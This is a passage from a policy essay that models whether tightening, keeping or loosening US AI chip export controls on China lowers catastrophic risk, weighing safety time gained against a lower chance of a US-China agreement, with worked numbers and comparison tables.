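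So a large lead did not prevent an agreement on a shared danger, but the trailing country would not accept a limit that kept it behind. If AI follows the same pattern, Beijing could agree to incident reports or tests for biological weapons while it is well behind, but would reject any limit on training that kept it there. A limit that held both countries to the same level, as MIRI proposes, would avoid that problem, but the United States would have to give up its lead. One case from another technology can't show that AI will follow the same pattern, particularly since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments just before the test ban.

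Washington and Beijing could also trade small steps, which would avoid having to decide whose concession comes first. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to decide by February whether data centres abroad may keep serving Chinese labs. It could license some of these data centres for 90 days at a time, on condition that the labs publish safety tests and let the operator confirm the size of their training runs. A lab that broke the terms would lose access at the next renewal. Washington would risk three months of rented compute, and Beijing would learn whether the US keeps renewing access for labs that comply.

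## Comparing tighter, unchanged and looser controls with numbers

Tighter controls may gain time for safety work, but they may also make an agreement less likely or China more reckless. A simple model can compare these effects. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured most of its inputs, but it shows which disagreements matter. Tightening lowers the overall risk if

M × S × R > F × A + W

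where

- M is the number of months that tightening adds to the US capability lead
- S is the share of those months that American developers spend on safety
- R is the risk that each of those months removes
- F is the fall in the chance of a US-China agreement on AI
- A is the risk that such an agreement would remove
- W is any risk that tightening adds through war or recklessness.

Risk here means the chance, in percentage points, of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

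Suppose tightening gains six months, developers spend a quarter of that time on safety, and each month of safety work lowers risk by 0.5 points. The safety work then lowers risk by 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75 points. If tightening also cuts the chance of an agreement by 5 points, and an agreement would lower risk by 20 points, that adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 point of risk, so tightening raises risk by 0.25 points overall. If developers spent half the extra time on safety, the safety work would lower risk by 1.5 points and tightening would help, unless it added more than 0.5 points of risk from war or recklessness.

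### What forecasts and debates suggest for the inputs

*The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022), written a week after the first chip rule, listed the open questions about the rule's effect on existential risk, including how long it would delay China, whether it would make conflict more likely and whether it would damage cooperation on other dangers. Experts still disagree about all three. No well-known survey directly collects estimates of the model's inputs, so the ranges have to come from forecasts and debates on related points.

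According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS thinks even very strict controls could not realistically keep the United States more than one or two years ahead. The lead is now about seven months, so such controls could add at most 5 to 17 months. Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls, told Mallaby that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any Chinese advantage in putting AI to use. Mallaby put the present lead at three to six months and thought that differences in how quickly companies build applications could matter more.

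Paul Triolo gave a similar figure, three months, in a 2025 debate at Johns Hopkins University (Mitchell, 2025, *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership*). He argued that the controls were not working, while his opponent, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, expected their effect to compound over time. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. That is probably true, but delaying China's progress could still be worthwhile.

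The Kent Clark Center asked leading American economists whether the controls would help keep the US dominant in semiconductors for ten years. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale wrote that her research had convinced her that past controls slowed China down. Iván Werning of MIT expected an effect in the short term but was much less certain about ten years. These answers are about the chip industry, so they are evidence that the controls delay China's hardware, but they don't show how many months of AI progress China loses as a result.

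In Dario Amodei's example, developers spend six months of a two-year lead on safety, or 25%. The longest recent American delay would use about 20% of a seven-month lead. Nobody has shown that developers would spend the same share of any extra months on safety.

The risk removed per month is even harder to estimate. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if developers make almost no dedicated effort and 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. That difference averages 0.57 percentage points a month over 120 months. But the best case also assumes far more political will, so time alone would remove less risk, and the first months may remove more than the last.

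### How likely an agreement is

Tighter controls can reduce the chance of an agreement by at most its current value. In August 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would both have joined a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035, according to the site's *Forecasting AI Futures*. An earlier version of the question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, stood at 35% for 2030, but only 19 people had answered it. Both forecasts came before the AI incidents and the US-China talks of 2026.

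If the chance is 16%, the 5-point fall in the example removes almost a third of it. One small forecast suggests that hostile acts could do even more damage. In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 forecasters gave a treaty a 5% chance if the United States did not ban TikTok or force its sale, and 1% if it did. That is an 80% fall, which from 16% would be about 13 points. However, the forecasters may have attributed only part of the fall to the ban itself, because a ban would also have been a sign that relations were already bad.

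The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 362 people between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. The largest group thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to binding global rules, and more than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. Most respondents lived in North America, and many were not AI specialists. Their answers suggest that an accident could change the chance of an agreement far more than a chip rule would.

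The strength of the agreement matters as much as its likelihood. A treaty that only required countries to report accidents would count in the Metaculus forecasts, but it might remove just 2 points of risk. If tighter controls made that treaty 5 points less likely, they would add 0.1 points of risk, a tenth of the amount in the example. Anyone who combines the odds of a weak treaty with the benefits of a strong one will exaggerate the harm from tightening controls.

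### Three sets of inputs

The table gives inputs that three kinds of people could plausibly accept for a large tightening of the controls.

| Input | Supporter of a US lead | Critic of the controls | Supporter of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months gained | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Share spent on safety | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Risk removed per month | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fall in the chance of an agreement | 1 point | 4 | 3 |
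| Risk an agreement would remove | 20 points | 20 | 60 |
| Added risk from war or recklessness | 0 | 0.2 points | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus cost | +1.3 points | −0.9 | −1.6 |

Supporters of a lead expect little diplomatic damage because, like McGuire, they doubt Beijing would bargain in good faith. McGuire said the Biden officials who designed the controls thought the return was "very positive, no matter what". In this model, that is true only if the controls do almost no harm. Supporters of a treaty think making AI safe will take many years, so a few extra months would reduce the risk only a little, while a long halt would reduce it a lot.

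Better chip counts would not settle this disagreement. If the critic accepted that tightening gains 12 months instead of 2 but kept their other inputs, they would still find that it does 0.4 points of harm. The supporter of a lead would change their mind only if tightening gained less than 2 months or cut the chance of an agreement by more than 7.5 points.

For the supporter of a treaty, the answer depends on whether controls make an agreement less likely or more likely. Participants in a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute wrote a scenario in which strict controls leave China at least five years behind. China at first resists a treaty limiting training runs, then joins because its access to AI compute depends on joining. If tightening raised the chance of an agreement by 3 points in this way, the treaty supporter's result would change from −1.6 to +2.0. That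 may be why some people who want a treaty also want strict controls.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The next table returns to the first example, where tightening does 0.25 points of harm, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Result at each end | Tightening helps if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months gained | 2 to 12 | −0.75 to +0.50 | Above 8 |
| Share spent on safety | 5% to 50% | −0.85 to +0.50 | Above 33% |
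| Risk removed per month | 0.1 to 1 point | −0.85 to +0.50 | Above 0.67 |
| Fall in the chance of an agreement | 0 to 13 points | +0.75 to −1.85 | Below 3.75 |
| Risk an agreement would remove | 5 to 60 points | +0.50 to −2.25 | Below 15 |
| Added risk from recklessness | −1 to +1 point | +0.75 to −1.25 | Below −0.25 |
| Added risk from war | −0.1 to +0.4 points | −0.15 to −0.65 | Below −0.25 |

The two inputs about an agreement change the result most. The recklessness input has the next largest effect, and its range includes negative numbers because game theorists disagree about whether a wider gap makes the trailing country more or less careful. The range assumes that Chinese labs have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and that tightening controls could raise or lower that chance by a tenth.

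Including the risk of a war over Taiwan does not reverse the answer if a war is counted as a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe. The range for that risk covers five years of the earlier estimates for the entire system of controls. If a war is counted as half as bad, the added risk is up to 2 points, which is more than the whole benefit of tightening.

The overall level of AI risk has little effect on whether tightening controls helps or harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People who think the risk is high will usually also think that safety work and an agreement would each remove more of it. If both of those amounts double, the benefit of tightening in the first example rises to 1.5 points and the harm to 2, so tightening still does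 more harm than good.

Without the added risks from war and recklessness, the inequality can be written as

M × S > F × (A / R)

The ratio A / R is the number of months of safety work that an agreement is worth. In the example it is 20 / 0.5 = 40 months, so a 5-point fall in the chance of an agreement loses two months on average, more than the one and a half that tightening gains. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If every month of that delay were worth as much as a month of safety work during a lead, the ratio would be 120, and tightening would do harm if it cut the chance of such a deal by more than 1.25 points.

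### The remote access rule and sales of older chips

Ending all Chinese rental of advanced chips abroad would add two to four months to the American lead, by the earlier formula for converting compute into time. If the November rule added three months and the other inputs were the same as in the first example, it would remove 3 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375 points of risk. The rule would reduce risk overall as long as it cut the chance of an agreement by less than 1.9 points, or about an eighth of a 16% chance.

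A large escalation would be hard to keep within that limit, but this rule could plausibly stay within it, since Beijing has responded mildly so far. Beijing could respond more harshly once the bureau starts refusing licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could also refuse only some licences. If it cut rented compute by half, the lead would grow by 1.0 to 1.7 months, a little less than half the gain from cutting it completely. But Beijing might still resent a partial ban nearly as much as a full one. The gain also depends on how easily companies can avoid the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese company can't avoid it just by having a foreign firm train the model.

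Selling older chips would shorten the American lead, by 1.4 to 2.3 months if China bought a million H200s, which is about the most that the January policy might allow. With the first example's inputs, losing two months would add 0.25 points of risk, so the sale would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 1.25 points to be worthwhile. The next table uses the three sets of views to compare each policy with leaving the controls as they were before November.

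| Policy | Whose inputs | Change in the lead | Change in the chance of an agreement | Added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the November rule | Supporter of a lead | +4 months | −0.5 points | 0 | +0.40 |
| Enforce the November rule | Critic | +1 month | −2 points | 0.1 points | −0.45 |
| Enforce the November rule | Supporter of a treaty | +3 months | −1.5 points | 0.05 points | −0.80 |
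| Sell H200s for nothing in return | Supporter of a lead | −2.3 months | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Sell H200s for nothing in return | Critic | −1 month | +1 point | 0 | +0.15 |
| Sell H200s for nothing in return | Supporter of a treaty | −2 months | −1 point | 0 | −0.70 |

With these inputs, the supporter of a lead would tighten the controls, the critic would loosen them, and the supporter of a treaty would leave them unchanged. The treaty supporter's result assumes that selling chips without conditions makes an agreement less likely, because Washington gives away something it could have traded. If Washington sold the same chips in return for limits that China would otherwise have refused, and the chance of an agreement rose by just 1 point, the treaty supporter's result would be +0.50.

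The critic's case for selling is weaker if Beijing does not want the chips. Allowing sales might then reduce the US lead only slightly but also earn little goodwill, and Nvidia's revenue would be the main thing at stake.

### What the model leaves out

The model estimates each policy's effect separately, but the effects depend on each other. If the November rule ended all renting, selling a million H200s would shorten the American lead by 2.0 to 3.3 months instead of 1.4 to 2.3, because China would start with fewer chips. Selling H200s after closing the rental route would therefore undo most of the gain from closing it.

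A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described its plan as giving up some of the American lead to gain years of alignment research, while expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave the agreement. On that view, a longer lead makes an agreement safer for Washington to sign. The model treats a longer lead and an agreement as competing goals, so it may understate the value of tightening for a government that intends to negotiate, and it overstates that value for one that would use a longer lead as a reason not to.

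The benefit of controls also depends on whether transformative AI arrives in two or three years or takes a decade or more, a question that ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, calls fundamental to the debate. A lead of months helps only if it lasts until the most dangerous systems appear. If there were a 50% chance that China had caught up in chips by then, the benefit in the first example would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.38. William Nordhaus of Yale told the Kent Clark Center that it was hard to see the United States preventing technology from leaking for more than a few years. McGuire expects the opposite for compute, because frontier training needs more chips each year and a shortage becomes harder to overcome.

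The comparison also leaves out the number of frontier developers. Participants in the 2023 workshop put the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. Only five or six people answered each question on average, but a difference of 17 percentage points would affect both the risk of accidents and the difficulty of reaching an agreement.

The model also leaves out who ends up in control of a superintelligence. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* criticises American researchers who reason that controls reduce the spread of AI and therefore reduce existential risk, without asking who should "hold the keys". By the earlier formula for the value of being first, someone who expects AI to stay under control might value the US getting there first 0.38 higher than China doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that made the US 5 percentage points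 more likely to be first would then be worth 0.019 on that scale, or 1.9 points, which is more than the benefit from safety work in the first example. For someone who expects a 90% risk of losing control, the same policy would be worth only 0.2 points.

Some people would reject any such scale. In a comment on poppinfresh's list, aogara wrote that it was probably better to lose Taiwan than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1%. Taiwan's 23 million people might not accept that trade, and nobody could prove them wrong by estimating chips or months.
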